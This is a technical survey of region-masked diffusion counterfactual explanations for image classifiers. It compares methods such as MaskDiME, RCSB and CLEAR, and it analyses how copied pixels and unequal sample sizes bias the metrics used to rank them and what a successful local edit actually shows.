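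On CelebA, C-VCE changed pixels by 0.0156 on average, compared with 0.0227 for a latent version of the method by Augustin and colleagues. C-VCE's flip rate was slightly lower, at 97.9% against 99.8%. When the task was to add a beard to a woman's face, C-VCE flipped the external classifier in 1.3% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the other method.

Oueslati and colleagues present it as a strength that C-VCE does not produce bearded women, because they are rare in the training data. This is a drawback for someone checking the classifier. The other method's edits had artefacts, but they showed that the classifier would often report a beard on a woman's face, which C-VCE would not have shown. C-VCE's new content comes from the concept layer, so it explains a separate classifier only indirectly.

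### Why latent edits leak

ECED, CLEAR and C-VCE can restrict changes to part of the latent, but the decoder redraws the whole picture. Stable Diffusion compresses a 512-by-512-pixel image into a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers per cell, 48 times fewer numbers than the image contains, so decoding even an unedited latent gives only an approximate copy. The decoder also uses neighbouring cells to draw each pixel, so an edit can spread beyond the edge of the mask. ECED also leaves a little noise in the final latent.

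The image given to the classifier therefore contains small changes outside the chosen region, as with the generator of Jacob and colleagues, and these changes may have helped flip the prediction.

In C-VCE, the background of the picture changes slightly even though the latent constraint holds exactly. At the last denoising step, the formula above returns the original latent everywhere outside the mask, but the algorithm then decodes the latent without restoring any original pixels.

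Luu and colleagues repair ECED's background before the edit begins. For each photograph, they run 500 optimisation steps, adjusting both the background latent and the decoder's weights until the decoded background resembles the original. They add a little noise at this stage to mimic the noise that will remain at the end. An earlier latent-blending method tuned the decoder after each edit, which would be far too slow for ECED's many rounds.

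The repair is only partial. On 100 images, the mean squared error of the background was 0.0050 after tuning and 0.0081 in the finished counterfactual. The complete procedure takes about 150 seconds per image.

CLEAR simply pastes the original pixels back after decoding. If $D$ is the decoder, $z_1$ the final latent and $M$ the last mask, the finished picture is

$$x' = M\odot D(z_1) + (\mathbf{1}-M)\odot x^*.$$

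The final paste makes the background exact, but it could also undo a flip that depended on the decoder's changes to the background. CLEAR prevents this by pasting the original pixels into every clean-image estimate before it goes to the classifier, as FastDiME does in pixel space. In the test on smiles, the flip rate was 99.6% with or without the final paste, but leaving it out produced a background error of 0.011 and raised the FID from 2.18 to 3.52. When the classifier was given the unpasted estimates, the FID rose to 9.74 and the number of changed facial attributes rose from 1.30 to 3.07.

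As Zeng and colleagues point out, preserving the background exactly does not prove that the mask is in the right place. It also doesn't guarantee a smooth join at the mask's edge.

### The circularity objection

A mask made from an attribution map leaves out any feature the map misses. Suppose the classifier in the jay example relies on the copyright caption, but the map marks only the bird's head. The diffusion model can then edit only the head. If it replaces the jay's head with a bulbul's and the prediction flips, the result seems to confirm the map, even though the mask prevented any change to the caption.

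A bad attribution map may go undetected because edits in the wrong place often succeed. When Sobieski and colleagues restricted edits to random masks covering 10 to 20% of the image, the edits flipped the classifier's prediction for 87.6% of the zebra and sorrel images. With the same settings, edits restricted to 20% regions from three well-known attribution methods, Occlusion, Grad-CAM and LIME, flipped 86.0 to 88.4%, about the same as with random masks. The other eight methods reached 93.6 to 98.4%, but most of them use the same kind of gradient that drives the edit.

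Luu and colleagues' check of ECED has the same weakness. They applied Score-CAM to several finished counterfactuals and found that the maps for the new class highlighted the edited features. But Score-CAM was also used to choose where to edit, so any kind of evidence it fails to detect would be missed in both steps.

The rules that turn a map into a mask also limit what the mask can show. FiRe and CLEAR keep only the largest connected patch, so if the evidence for a smile lies around both the mouth and the eyes, a single mask may include only the mouth. A fixed percentage guarantees a region of roughly the expected size, even if the classifier's evidence is spread over the whole picture.

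Outlines and drawn regions don't depend on the classifier, so they avoid the circularity of testing a classifier on a region it helped to select. However, they cover only the regions that someone thought to test. A sensible control for an attribution mask is to repeat the edit in other regions of the same size. If those edits flip the prediction just as easily, the flip gives no reason to prefer the region in the mask.

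### Can a moving mask correct itself?

A fixed attribution mask depends on one map of the unedited photograph. A moving mask gets a new map at each step, so it could recover if the first map missed something. Three ablations are relevant to this difference, but their FIDs can be compared only within a method, because MaskDiME's test used smaller images from a different dataset.

| Method | Mask | FID | Attributes changed | Flip rate (%) |
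|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskDiME | None | 15.94 | 5.71 | 100.0 |
| MaskDiME | Fixed | 4.21 | 2.98 | 99.7 |
| MaskDiME | Moving | 0.71 | 2.78 | 100.0 |
| CLEAR | Fixed (first mask kept) | 3.40 | 1.57 | 93.7 |
| CLEAR | Moving | 2.18 | 1.30 | 99.6 |
| FiRe without early stopping or adaptive guidance | None | 19.13 | 2.95 | 95.2 |
| FiRe without early stopping or adaptive guidance | Moving, as in MaskDiME | 9.41 | 1.75 | 93.7 |
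| FiRe without early stopping or adaptive guidance | Growing hard mask and soft mask | 3.97 | 1.44 | 99.9 |

CLEAR provides the strongest evidence that moving the mask can fix failed edits. Edits inside the first mask failed on 6.3% of images, and letting the mask move reduced this to 0.4%. In MaskDiME, edits inside a fixed mask already flipped the classifier's prediction for nearly every image, so moving the mask mainly improved realism. Some of that improvement may come from less editing, because a pixel that enters the mask late starts from a noisy copy of the original and has few steps left to change.

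However, these results show only that moving the mask can lead to a region where the edit works, and the results with random masks show that many regions work. Each new map also comes from the same attribution method. Recomputing the map can correct random errors, such as noise in a single gradient, but it can't reveal a kind of evidence that the method always misses.

The edit can reinforce a poor choice of region. In CLEAR, Grad-CAM analyses an image whose new content lies only inside the current mask. Once evidence for the target class appears there, Grad-CAM is likely to highlight the same area again, regardless of where the first mask was. Gradient masks have nearly the opposite problem, because the classifier's gradient fades as the edit succeeds. MaskDiME's last masks therefore probably depend on the weakest gradients, even though the last mask determines which changes remain in the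 final image.

A mask that moves freely can also interrupt an edit. When Zeng and colleagues gave FiRe a moving mask like MaskDiME's, the flip rate fell from 95.2% to 93.7%, while their own pair of masks raised it to 99.9%. They attribute the difference to regions leaving the moving mask before their changes were complete. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, since their version also blurs the edges of the visible region. FiRe's hard mask can add a region that an earlier map missed but can't remove a wrong one, although the soft mask can hide the changes made there.

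MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR come from one research group at the Technical University of Denmark, with largely the same authors, and all three ablations use smiles. A smile is a favourable case because everyone knows roughly where it should appear. According to *MaskDiME*, noisy gradients may put the mask in the wrong place on ImageNet, where there are generally no annotations of the correct region to check it against.

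## What the standard scores measure when most pixels are copied

When no annotations mark the correct region, researchers compare counterfactual methods by flip rate, FID, sFID, S³ and COUT. The flip rate depends only on the classifier's final predictions. The other four scores tend to improve when an edit leaves more of the photograph unchanged, which gives mask-based methods an advantage regardless of the content generated inside the mask.

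### Definitions

For $I$ edited images $x_i$ with target classes $y_i$, the flip rate is

$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_k f(k\mid x_i)=y_i\big].$$

It rewards any flip, whether or not a person can see what changed.

To compute FID, one passes the real and the edited images through Inception, a fixed image-recognition network, and takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in each set. With $r$ for the real images and $e$ for the edited ones,

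$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_e\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_e-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_e)^{1/2}\big).$$

FID is lower when the overall statistics of the edited images are closer to those of the photographs. It compares whole sets, so a low value does not show that any particular edit is realistic.

For sFID, Jeanneret and colleagues split the dataset in two, edit the images in one half, and compute FID between those edits and the originals in the other half. They repeat this ten times and average the results.

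S³, or SimSiam similarity, is the cosine similarity between the features of the factual image, $r^*$, and those of the counterfactual, $r$:

$$S^3=\frac{r^*\cdot r}{\lVert r^*\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}.$$

S³ uses features from SimSiam, a network trained without class labels. Jeanneret and colleagues introduced the score because the existing measure used a face-recognition network, which is unsuitable for images of other subjects, such as zebras. Even unrelated images can score well above zero. In their test on CelebA-HQ, random pairs of faces had an average S³ of 0.43.

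S³ is higher when the edited image is closer to the original, even if the edit failed to change the classifier's prediction. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi et al., 2023) compares two versions of its method, LDCE, with two versions of ACE on three pairs of ImageNet classes. Across these results, S³ and flip rate had a rank correlation of -0.83. A method that often fails probably leaves many images almost unchanged, which raises its S³.

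COUT follows the classifier's output while the edit goes in piece by piece. One starts from the factual image $x^{(0)}$ and inserts the edited pixels in $M$ steps, the most changed first, until the image equals the counterfactual $x^{(M)}$. If $y^*$ is the original class,

$$\mathrm{COUT}=A_y-A_{y^*},\qquad A_k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\tfrac12\Big(f(k\mid x^{(m)})+f(k\mid x^{(m+1)})\Big).$$

Sobieski and colleagues print a minus sign between the two terms in the brackets. This must be a misprint, because the terms for the intermediate images would then cancel out. COUT is 0 if the probability moves from the original class to the target class at a steady rate, and close to 1 if it moves almost at once.

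A small mask guarantees a high COUT whenever the classifier confidently assigns the counterfactual to the target class. Suppose that each step inserts an equal share of the image's pixels and that the edit changes only a share $a$ of them. Once the changed pixels are inserted, the image is identical to the counterfactual. If the classifier is then certain of the target class, the remaining steps contribute $1-a$, and the earlier ones contribute at least $-a$. COUT is therefore at least $1-2a$, which is 0.8 for a region covering 10% of the image, 0.4 for one covering 30%, and −1, the lowest possible score, for an edit that changes every pixel.

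### An invisible edit scores almost perfectly

An adversarial example with noise too faint to see flips the classifier, so it counts as a success in the flip rate. The features for FID and S³ come from other networks, which such noise usually affects very little, so a set of these images would have an FID near 0 and an S³ near 1. Its sFID would be about the same as for unedited photographs. The only poor score could be a low COUT, depending on how the noise is spread over the image. These images would explain nothing to a viewer, yet their FID would be better than that of every method in the published comparisons.

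The raw output of ACE's attack, before the merge with the original, comes fairly close to this case. For smiles on CelebA-HQ, its S³ was 0.993, compared with 0.988 for the finished counterfactuals and 0.940 for DiME, although Jeanneret and colleagues note that the raw output can contain artefacts not found in real photographs. Detecting adversarial flips requires another kind of score, such as the non-adversarial rate.

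### How copying lowers FID

A simplified model shows how copied pixels reduce FID. Inception averages each feature over all positions in the image. If the feature at each position depended only on nearby pixels, editing a share $a$ of the image would shift this average by $a$ times the average shift inside the edited region. The first term of FID squares the shift, so a change confined to 10% of the image would add only 1% as much to this term as the same kind of change over the whole image, and a change confined to 30% would add 9% as much. In reality each feature depends on a wide area, so the reduction is smaller.

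Sobieski and colleagues tested RCSB with regions covering 20% and 30% of the image, changing only the size of the region and keeping the same classifier, generator and guidance. The larger region increased the FID from 9.5 to 13.0 for zebras and sorrels, from 23.4 to 30.2 for cheetahs and cougars, and from 31.3 to 41.1 for the two breeds of cat. A difference of about a third in FID between two methods may therefore mean only that one edited a larger area.

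Regions chosen without regard to the animal can even improve the score. With random irregular masks covering 10 to 20% of the image, RCSB reached an FID of 6.7 for zebras and sorrels, better than the 8.0 in its main results. Sobieski and colleagues explain that these masks often miss the pixels that matter most to the classifier, so much of the region may stay unchanged. CLEAR's final paste also lowers the FID, without changing anything inside the mask.

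### How far sFID corrects this

Jeanneret and colleagues introduced sFID because they expected untouched pixels to dominate FID. A set of edits shares faces, backgrounds and lighting with its own originals, along with any peculiarities of the sample. sFID removes this match by comparing the edits with different originals. For age on CelebA-HQ, this reverses the ranking of two methods. The L2 version of ACE has a better FID than DiME (16.4 against 18.7) but a slightly worse sFID (28.2 against 27.8).

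However, copied pixels still come from a real photograph, whichever photographs the edits are compared with, so an edit that copies 90% of its pixels keeps most of its advantage. When RCSB's region grew from 20% to 30%, sFID rose by 3.0, 6.8 and 8.2 on the three pairs, almost as much as FID, which rose by 3.5, 6.8 and 9.8. Some of this increase may be a real loss of quality, since larger gaps are harder to fill, but sFID clearly does not remove the effect of area.

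On small datasets, sFID also consists largely of sampling error. On CelebA-HQ smiles, CLEAR, MaskDiME, RCSB and the L1 version of ACE have FIDs of 2.2 to 3.2 but sFIDs of 17.4 to 20.2. Most of each sFID is probably the distance between two small sets of real faces.

### Results across methods

The table combines results listed in *MaskDiME* with Zeng and colleagues' results for CLEAR. DVCE is the method of Augustin and colleagues. LDCE edits the latent of a diffusion model and discards the parts of the classifier's gradient that conflict with what the diffusion model has learned about the target class. The LDCE version in the table uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet's class labels. DiME, LDCE and DVCE don't use a mask. The RCSB results on ImageNet are for regions covering 10% of the image.

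| Method | Zebra–sorrel: FID | sFID | S³ | COUT | Flip rate (%) | Cheetah–cougar: FID | Two cat breeds: FID | CelebA smile: FID | sFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 222.9 | 243.2 | 0.19 | -0.31 | 0.0 | 268.2 | 322.8 | 3.17 | 4.89 |
| FastDiME | 96.5 | 103.5 | 0.22 | -0.44 | 14.0 | 133.0 | 193.6 | 4.18 | 6.13 |
| LDCE | 84.2 | 107.2 | 0.78 | -0.06 | 88.0 | 71.0 | 102.7 | – | – |
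| ACE, L1 | 84.5 | 122.7 | 0.92 | -0.45 | 47.0 | 70.2 | 93.6 | 1.27 | 3.97 |
| ACE, L2 | 67.7 | 98.4 | 0.90 | -0.25 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 107.3 | 1.90 | 4.56 |
| DVCE | 33.1 | 43.9 | 0.62 | -0.21 | 57.8 | 46.9 | 46.6 | – | – |
| MaskDiME | 32.5 | 39.7 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 99.7 | 37.4 | 36.2 | 0.71 | 3.29 |
| CLEAR | 24.3 | 31.3 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 99.9 | 21.6 | 26.7 | – | – |
| RCSB | 8.0 | 16.2 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 94.7 | 17.2 | 23.0 | 2.98 | 4.79 |

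RCSB's FID is about a quarter of MaskDiME's on zebras and sorrels but about four times MaskDiME's for smiles on CelebA, so FID doesn't show that either method is more realistic in general. MaskDiME's lead on smiles is much smaller on the larger images of CelebA-HQ, where its FID is 2.51 and RCSB's is 3.04. On zebras and sorrels, MaskDiME has the better S³, COUT and flip rate despite its higher FID.

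*MaskDiME* attributes its higher FID on ImageNet to the difficulty of a dataset with many classes, but RCSB faced the same difficulty. Mask area may be part of the reason. RCSB's regions cover a fixed 10% of the image, whereas MaskDiME selects the top 10% of pixels and expands each into a 5-by-5 square. If those pixels were scattered at random, the squares would cover about 93% of the image. Real gradients cluster, so the true area must be smaller. But ImageNet's noisy gradients probably cluster less than those for a smile, which are likely to gather around the mouth and keep the mask small.

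The generators also differ. RCSB uses a network trained for inpainting, which is a clear advantage for redrawing an animal's coat. A mask that moves may work better for smiles, because a smile changes the shape of the mouth and cheeks. The published results do not separate these causes.

### Copied figures and unequal samples

Five papers list the same ImageNet scores for ACE, but only Jeanneret and colleagues measured them. Farid and colleagues copied the scores, and Sobieski and colleagues took them from that paper along with the LDCE results. The same numbers appear again in *MaskDiME* and in the comparison by Zeng and colleagues.

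The FID scores of 67.7 to 84.5 for ACE and LDCE on zebras and sorrels cannot be compared directly with RCSB's 8.0, because the sample sizes differed and a small sample inflates FID, as it did for RePaint and MCG. Sobieski and colleagues edited about 2,000 images per pair with RCSB. Farid and colleagues write that they used ACE's "smaller evaluation protocol" because ACE takes so much computation. All the ImageNet flip rates for ACE and LDCE are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 images per pair.

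A second test of LDCE and DVCE shows how much the protocol can affect FID. Farid and colleagues ran both methods on 10,000 ImageNet images from many classes, and LDCE had the better FID, 14.0 against 23.9. In the table, LDCE's FID is much worse, 84.2 against 33.1. DVCE's score in the table comes from a new run by Sobieski and colleagues on their larger sample, while LDCE's comes from the small sample. The classes and DVCE's settings also changed, so sample size may not explain the whole reversal.

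The main text of *MaskDiME* does not give the number of ImageNet images used, so even the comparison with RCSB may involve samples of different sizes. A flip rate of 99.7% implies at least a few hundred images.

Papers also differ in whether they include failed edits when computing FID. Jeanneret and colleagues describe FID as a comparison between the original images and the successful counterfactuals only. *MaskDiME* reports an FID of 222.9 for DiME, taken from Sobieski and colleagues, who must have included failures because DiME had no successful counterfactuals on this task. When only successes are included, a low flip rate leaves many originals without an edited counterpart, which could itself raise the FID. This might be why the L1 version of ACE has a worse FID than the L2 version for zebras and sorrels, where its flip rate was only 47%, but a better one on the other two pairs.

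The CelebA comparison is more reliable because *MaskDiME* follows ACE's protocol and reuses the classifier and diffusion weights from earlier work. However, it still copies the scores of the competing methods, and its table does not give the area each method edited.

### Which comparisons are sound

FID, sFID, S³ and COUT are comparable between two masked methods if both edit the same images for the same classifier within regions of equal area. Both methods then copy the same share of pixels, so differences in the scores come from the new content. The simplest way to keep the areas equal is to give both methods the same masks. The test of RCSB against DDRM comes closest to such a comparison, since both used automatically chosen regions and about 2,000 images.

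None of these four scores is a fair way to compare a masked method with an unmasked one. Copied pixels directly improve FID and S³, sFID removes only part of that advantage, and COUT has the guaranteed minimum for small regions. Flip rates can be compared, although the masked method has the harder task because it is allowed to change fewer pixels.

Since the bias always favours masked methods, a good score from an unmasked method is still informative. DVCE copies no pixels, yet its FID for zebras and sorrels is 33.1, close to MaskDiME's 32.5. If the samples were similar, DVCE's new content may well be more realistic, though DVCE flipped only 57.8% of the images. Computing FID on crops around the edited region, with the same crop size for both methods, would be a fairer test of realism.

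### Tests with a known answer

Even a fair comparison of realism would not show whether an edit reveals what the classifier relies on. *MaskDiME* acknowledges that the lack of ground-truth annotations makes this difficult to check, and that large unmodified regions may bias FID.

A few tests avoid the problem by planting a known cue in the images. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, added a mark resembling a copyright tag to the corner of CelebA photographs so that it correlated with smiling. A classifier trained on these photographs learned to use the tag, and the researchers knew exactly where it was. They built similar tests from synthetic images of squares and from microscope images of tissue.

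Their main score measures whether the explanations help to repair the classifier. A simulated user who knows the right answer examines the counterfactuals and proposes corrections to the training data. After retraining, the researchers measure accuracy on images without the planted correlation:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}}{1-\text{accuracy before}}.$$

A gain of 100% means that retraining removed every error. In the test with the tag, DiME flipped 88.5% of the images but had a gain of only 3.0%, while ACE flipped 34.0% and had a gain of 37.8%. For a second classifier with a different architecture, DiME flipped 90.0% and had a gain of -0.4%. A high flip rate is therefore weak evidence that the explanations are useful.

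SCE, Bender and colleagues' own method, achieved the best results. It follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier and restores original pixels after every step. It flipped 94.0% of the images for the first classifier, with a gain of 69.6%, and 66.5% for the second, with a gain of 30.9%. Bender and colleagues also designed the test, and they did not include RCSB or MaskDiME. They did not report FID or S³ either, so it is unclear whether methods that do well on those scores are any better at exposing a planted shortcut.

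## Whether a local edit shows why the decision changed

Ordinary photographs contain no planted cue, so researchers have no known answer to check an explanation against. Sobieski and colleagues instead defend local edits with a causal argument. They write that when only the jay's head or only its body may change, one can "state with certainty" which of the two accounts for the new prediction. The argument is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than a viewer is likely to draw from the edit.

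### From the edit to a cause

Let $F(x)$ be the class to which the classifier gives the highest probability, $a$ the original class and $x'$ the edited image. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. $x'$ and $x^*$ are identical outside the region $R$.
2. $F(x^*) = a$ and $F(x') = y$.
3. The prediction depends only on the pixels the classifier receives.
4. Therefore, the change inside $R$ caused the prediction to change from $a$ to $y$.

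The conclusion follows because the two inputs differ only in the edited region. Restoring the region's original content would restore the original prediction. Premise 3 holds for any classifier that always gives the same output for the same image. Premise 1 holds for RCSB, but not for latent methods that decode the whole picture and slightly alter the background.

The same reasoning applies to the unrestricted edit of the jay, but it shows only that the changes to the head, feathers, branch and caption together caused the flip. A mask narrows the cause to a region that can be chosen in advance.

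Even then, the conclusion applies only to the region's content as a whole, in one photograph. If the new head has a different beak, eye and crest, any one of them may have been enough to change the decision. Sobieski and colleagues warn against concluding that the new features of the head are "explicitly and exclusively responsible" for the prediction.

### Sufficiency, necessity and reliance

A flip shows that a region is sufficient. With the rest of the image unchanged, at least one realistic filling makes the classifier predict the target class:

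$$F(x_R,\, x^*_{\setminus R}) = y \quad \text{for some realistic } x_R.$$

It is easy to mistake this for necessity, which would mean that the prediction could not become $y$ while the region kept its original content:

$$F(x^*_R,\, x_{\setminus R}) \neq y \quad \text{for every realistic } x_{\setminus R}.$$

In the edits that turned a cat into a tiger, adding tiger colouring to the paws alone flipped the prediction, and so did adding it to the snout alone. Each edit was sufficient, but neither was necessary. The same is true whenever edits in two separate regions each flip a prediction. Someone who saw only the snout edit would have a correct explanation but would not know that editing the paws would also have flipped the prediction.

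An edited region is also rarely strictly necessary for changing the decision, because a generator allowed to redraw everything except the snout could add a tiger next to the cat. It is more useful to test whether edits of the same size elsewhere change the decision equally well.

A flip also doesn't show that the classifier relied on the region for its original prediction. Let

$$m(x) = \log f(\text{cat} \mid x) - \log f(\text{tiger} \mid x),$$

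so that the classifier prefers "cat" when $m$ is positive. Suppose that each part of the image adds a fixed amount to $m$: 5 for the head, 1 for the background and 0 for the paws. The total is 6, so the prediction is "cat". If tiger-coloured paws contribute −7, the total falls to −1 and the prediction becomes "tiger", although the original paws contributed nothing. Real classifiers do not add up evidence so simply, but the example is enough to show that the inference can fail.

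The same is true of edits between unrelated classes. In a test on unusual class pairs, Sobieski and colleagues used RCSB to replace a cauliflower with a Maltese dog. The flip is evidence that the classifier recognises a Maltese, but it reveals little about how the classifier recognised the cauliflower. To study the original prediction, one would replace the region with neutral content, as Chang and colleagues did with fillings generated without classifier guidance. In the invented cat example, neutral paws would leave $m$ at 6.

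In the photograph of two cucumbers, turning one into a zucchini changes the prediction, which Sobieski and colleagues present as an unusual reasoning pattern. But the classifier must give a single label to a picture that now contains both vegetables, so either answer would be reasonable. The change shows that the new zucchini outweighed the remaining evidence for "cucumber", not that the other cucumber had no effect on the original prediction. Editing that one instead might also have changed the prediction. Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations do not reveal how interactions between objects affect the decision.

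### Which property of the region mattered

A mask limits an edit to one region of the image, but a single edit can change that region's colour, texture and shape at once. In their October 2024 preprint, Sobieski and colleagues wrote that the edit from "lemon" to "orange" increased trust in the classifier, because making the lemons more orange "correctly modifies its decision". In the published paper, they wrote only that the change was consistent with human intuition.

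The weaker wording is better supported. The bridge redraws every pixel in the region, so the texture of the peel, the highlights and the outlines may have changed along with the colour. The classifier may have responded to any of these, or to the average colour of the whole image, which also shifted.

In other edits the mixture is visible. White storks and black storks differ mainly in colour, but when Sobieski and colleagues changed one into the other, the bird's shape also changed considerably. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (2026) shows an edit that removed an Egyptian cat's spots and gave it a fluffy texture. Either change might have been enough to make the classifier predict "Persian cat".

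Further edits could separate the properties. For the lemons, one could make a version with the new colour and the old texture, and another with the old colour and the new texture. With $m_{ct}$ for the margin between "lemon" and "orange", where $c$ and $t$ are 1 if the colour or texture is new and 0 if it is old, the quantity

$$m_{11} - m_{10} - m_{01} + m_{00}$$

measures how much of the effect depends on the combination. If it is close to zero, the two properties act independently on the margin. The drawback is that a recoloured lemon may look unlike any real fruit, and the classifier's response to it may then be unreliable.

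*Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* describes a method that is meant to limit how many traits change during the edit itself. Besides a mask, it uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an internal representation of the image into many separate features, and penalises edits that change many traits. On CelebA, the penalty raised COUT, a measure of how few pixels are enough to move the prediction, from 0.70 to 0.76 for smiles and from 0.75 to 0.82 for age. On the larger images of CelebA-HQ, COUT rose for smiles but fell slightly for age, from 0.64 to 0.62. COUT does not count traits, so these results do not show that fewer traits changed.

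### Random masks also flip most predictions

The cat had at least two sufficient regions, and the random-mask experiment by Sobieski and colleagues suggests that most photographs have many. The masks came from the set used to train the bridge and stood in for regions drawn by users. Besides masks covering 10 to 20% of the image, Sobieski and colleagues tested larger ones. The guidance scale and starting time were the same as in two of their tests with attribution regions, which allows a comparison of flip rates:

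| Region | Zebra–sorrel (%) | Cheetah–cougar (%) | Two cat breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10–20% of the image | 87.6 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| From an attribution map, 20% | 97.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Random, 20–30% of the image | 92.2 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| From an attribution map, 30% | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The attribution regions worked better, but they also tended to be larger than the random masks in the same comparison.

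These results most plausibly mean that editing any of many different parts of the animal is enough to change the classifier's decision, unless some of the flips are adversarial. In their examples of sorrels turned into zebras, Sobieski and colleagues observed that the edits concentrated where the mask crossed the animal and left most of the background alone. An irregular mask covering at least a tenth of the image probably touches the animal somewhere, so the results do not mean that editing a patch of sky works as well as editing the animal's face.

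The averages also imply that most photographs would flip under more than one mask. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a random mask flips photograph $i$. Two independently drawn masks both succeed with an average probability of

$$\mathbb{E}[p_i^2] \;\geq\; (\mathbb{E}[p_i])^2 = 0.876^2 \approx 0.77$$

for zebras and sorrels, and at least 0.93 for the other two pairs. If each mask covers 15% of the image and the masks favour no particular position, they overlap on only about 2% of the image on average. Two largely separate regions would thus usually both be sufficient.

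In another experiment, Sobieski and colleagues steered the mask away from the pixels that seemed most important. They set the highest attribution scores to zero, then selected a region covering 10% of the image from the scores that remained. The flip rates were:

| Scores set to zero | Zebra–sorrel (%) | Cheetah–cougar (%) | Two cat breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Highest 10% | 91.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
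| Highest 30% | 85.7 | 97.4 | 98.5 |
| Highest 50% | 78.5 | 93.1 | 94.6 |
| Highest 70% | 79.2 | 95.7 | 94.2 |

The edits became less reliable, but more than three quarters still succeeded in every test. The masks did not completely exclude the top pixels, because the procedure selects whole cells of 16 pixels, which can include pixels whose scores had been set to zero. The guidance was also twice as strong as with the random masks, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

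Bayes' rule shows how little a successful flip adds to the case for a particular region. The odds that the classifier relied on the region increase by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{flip} \mid \text{the classifier relied on the region})}{P(\text{flip} \mid \text{it did not})}.$$

The numerator is at most 1. If random masks represent regions the classifier did not rely on, the denominator is 0.876 for zebras and sorrels, so the factor is at most 1.14 for that pair and at most 1.04 for the other two. The true factor may be somewhat higher because some random masks cover evidence the classifier used.

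Flip rates also don't distinguish well between different ways of computing a mask. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* edited 100 images of zebras and sorrels in latent space, without a mask and with four kinds of mask. Each of the five versions flipped 98–100% of the predictions, even though one kind of mask failed to keep the change local. The high flip rates in *MaskDiME* are therefore not enough to show that its masks focus on "decision-relevant regions", as the paper says they do.

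### Confirmation bias and the choice of mask

Sobieski and colleagues introduced the region constraint partly to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. When the jay is edited without the constraint, a viewer can attribute the classifier's new decision to whichever of the four changes seems most sensible. If only the head has changed, the viewer can't choose among several changes.

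But someone still has to choose the mask, and the same bias can affect that choice. With the arctic fox, a user who suspected the ears and muzzle and another who suspected the paws and belly would each see the decision flip and probably stop there. Even random masks succeed on about nine images in ten, so the test will rarely rule out either user's guess.

The bias can also affect how people interpret the new content. The preprint's remark about trust is an example, because the edit matched what people know about lemons and oranges. Only the lemons were allowed to change, so a classifier that also relied on the surrounding fruit could have led to the same edit. In the published paper, Sobieski and colleagues caution that a counterfactual does not rule out shortcuts that the edit left untouched, and that their method may make users overconfident, especially when the region looks appealing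 and comes from a source other than the classifier.

### User studies

Sobieski and colleagues asked 15 people with a background in machine learning to compare masked and unmasked counterfactuals of the same photographs. The participants also saw maps of how each edit differed from its original. Thirteen of them (86.6%) found the masked edits more useful for understanding the classifier. If they had chosen at random, the probability that at least 13 would have preferred the masked edits is about 0.4%.

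The study is good evidence that these participants preferred the masked edits, but not that they understood the classifier better. Nobody tested whether they could predict its decisions on new images. The masked examples came from the paper's figures, which may show the method at its best. The unmasked ones came from the method of Augustin and colleagues, which uses a different generator and a second, robust classifier, so the mask was not the only difference.

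The participants generally said that the masked changes were more localised, easier to interpret and better aligned with human intuition. But an explanation that matches intuition may still be wrong about the model, because the classifier may not work the way people expect. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) used human evaluation to study counterfactuals for several types of classifier and found a gap between human reasoning and the models' behaviour.

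In the same study, 14 of the 15 participants preferred being able to choose the region themselves. They liked being able to check regions that made sense to people, and thought domain experts could use this to examine a classifier more thoroughly. Choosing the region helps users who have a specific hypothesis, but it also gives their expectations more influence over the result.

Sobieski and colleagues ran a second study with 11 other participants and five misclassified photographs. For each photograph, the participants saw example images of the wrong and the correct class, the editable region, and a series of edits that corrected the prediction. On average, about 80% said they could identify the features that had been missing, and their descriptions almost always matched what the edits had added. This shows that people can interpret the edits. The study had no group with unmasked edits,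 so it cannot show whether the mask helped. A correct description of the added features also does not prove that the classifier needed all of them.

### Comparing several regions

A defender of local edits can reply that more than one region can be edited. Sobieski and colleagues compare edits to the jay's head with edits to its body, and edits to the cat's paws with edits to its snout. These pairs are more informative than any single edit because they show that several kinds of evidence can lead the classifier to predict the target class.

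Bender and colleagues automate part of this comparison. Their method, SCE, generates one counterfactual and then blocks the changes it made, so that the next must flip the prediction in a different way. They illustrate this with a classifier that responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first edit removes the bow tie, the second must leave it in place and may remove the hat instead. In another example, darkening the hair changes the classifier's decision from "blond" to "not blond", but so does adding a beard. A user who saw only the darker hair would have no reason to suspect that beards mattered. However, SCE finds few alternatives, and Bender and colleagues generated only one or two counterfactuals per image in their experiments.

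To test a claim about a particular region $A$, a user could proceed as follows:

1. **Record the expectation.** Choose $A$ before running any edits, and write down which property of it should matter.
2. **Choose comparison regions.** Draw several masks with the same area as $A$ and a similar shape, some on the object and some on the background.
3. **Use several seeds.** Edit every region with the same settings and about 20 different noise patterns. A single run shows just one possible filling.
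4. **Weaken the guidance.** Lower the guidance scale until the flip rates differ. On zebras and sorrels, with regions covering 15% of the image and a starting time of 0.6, the flip rate was 99.4% at a scale of 4, 98.6% at 3 and 94.8% at 2. When every region is close to 100%, the comparison cannot reveal any differences.
5. **Edit the complement.** Keep $A$ fixed and change the rest of the image. If the prediction flips, $A$ is not necessary.
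6. **Turn off the guidance.** Fill $A$ without the classifier and check whether the original label survives. If the label often disappears, the classifier probably relied on what was there.

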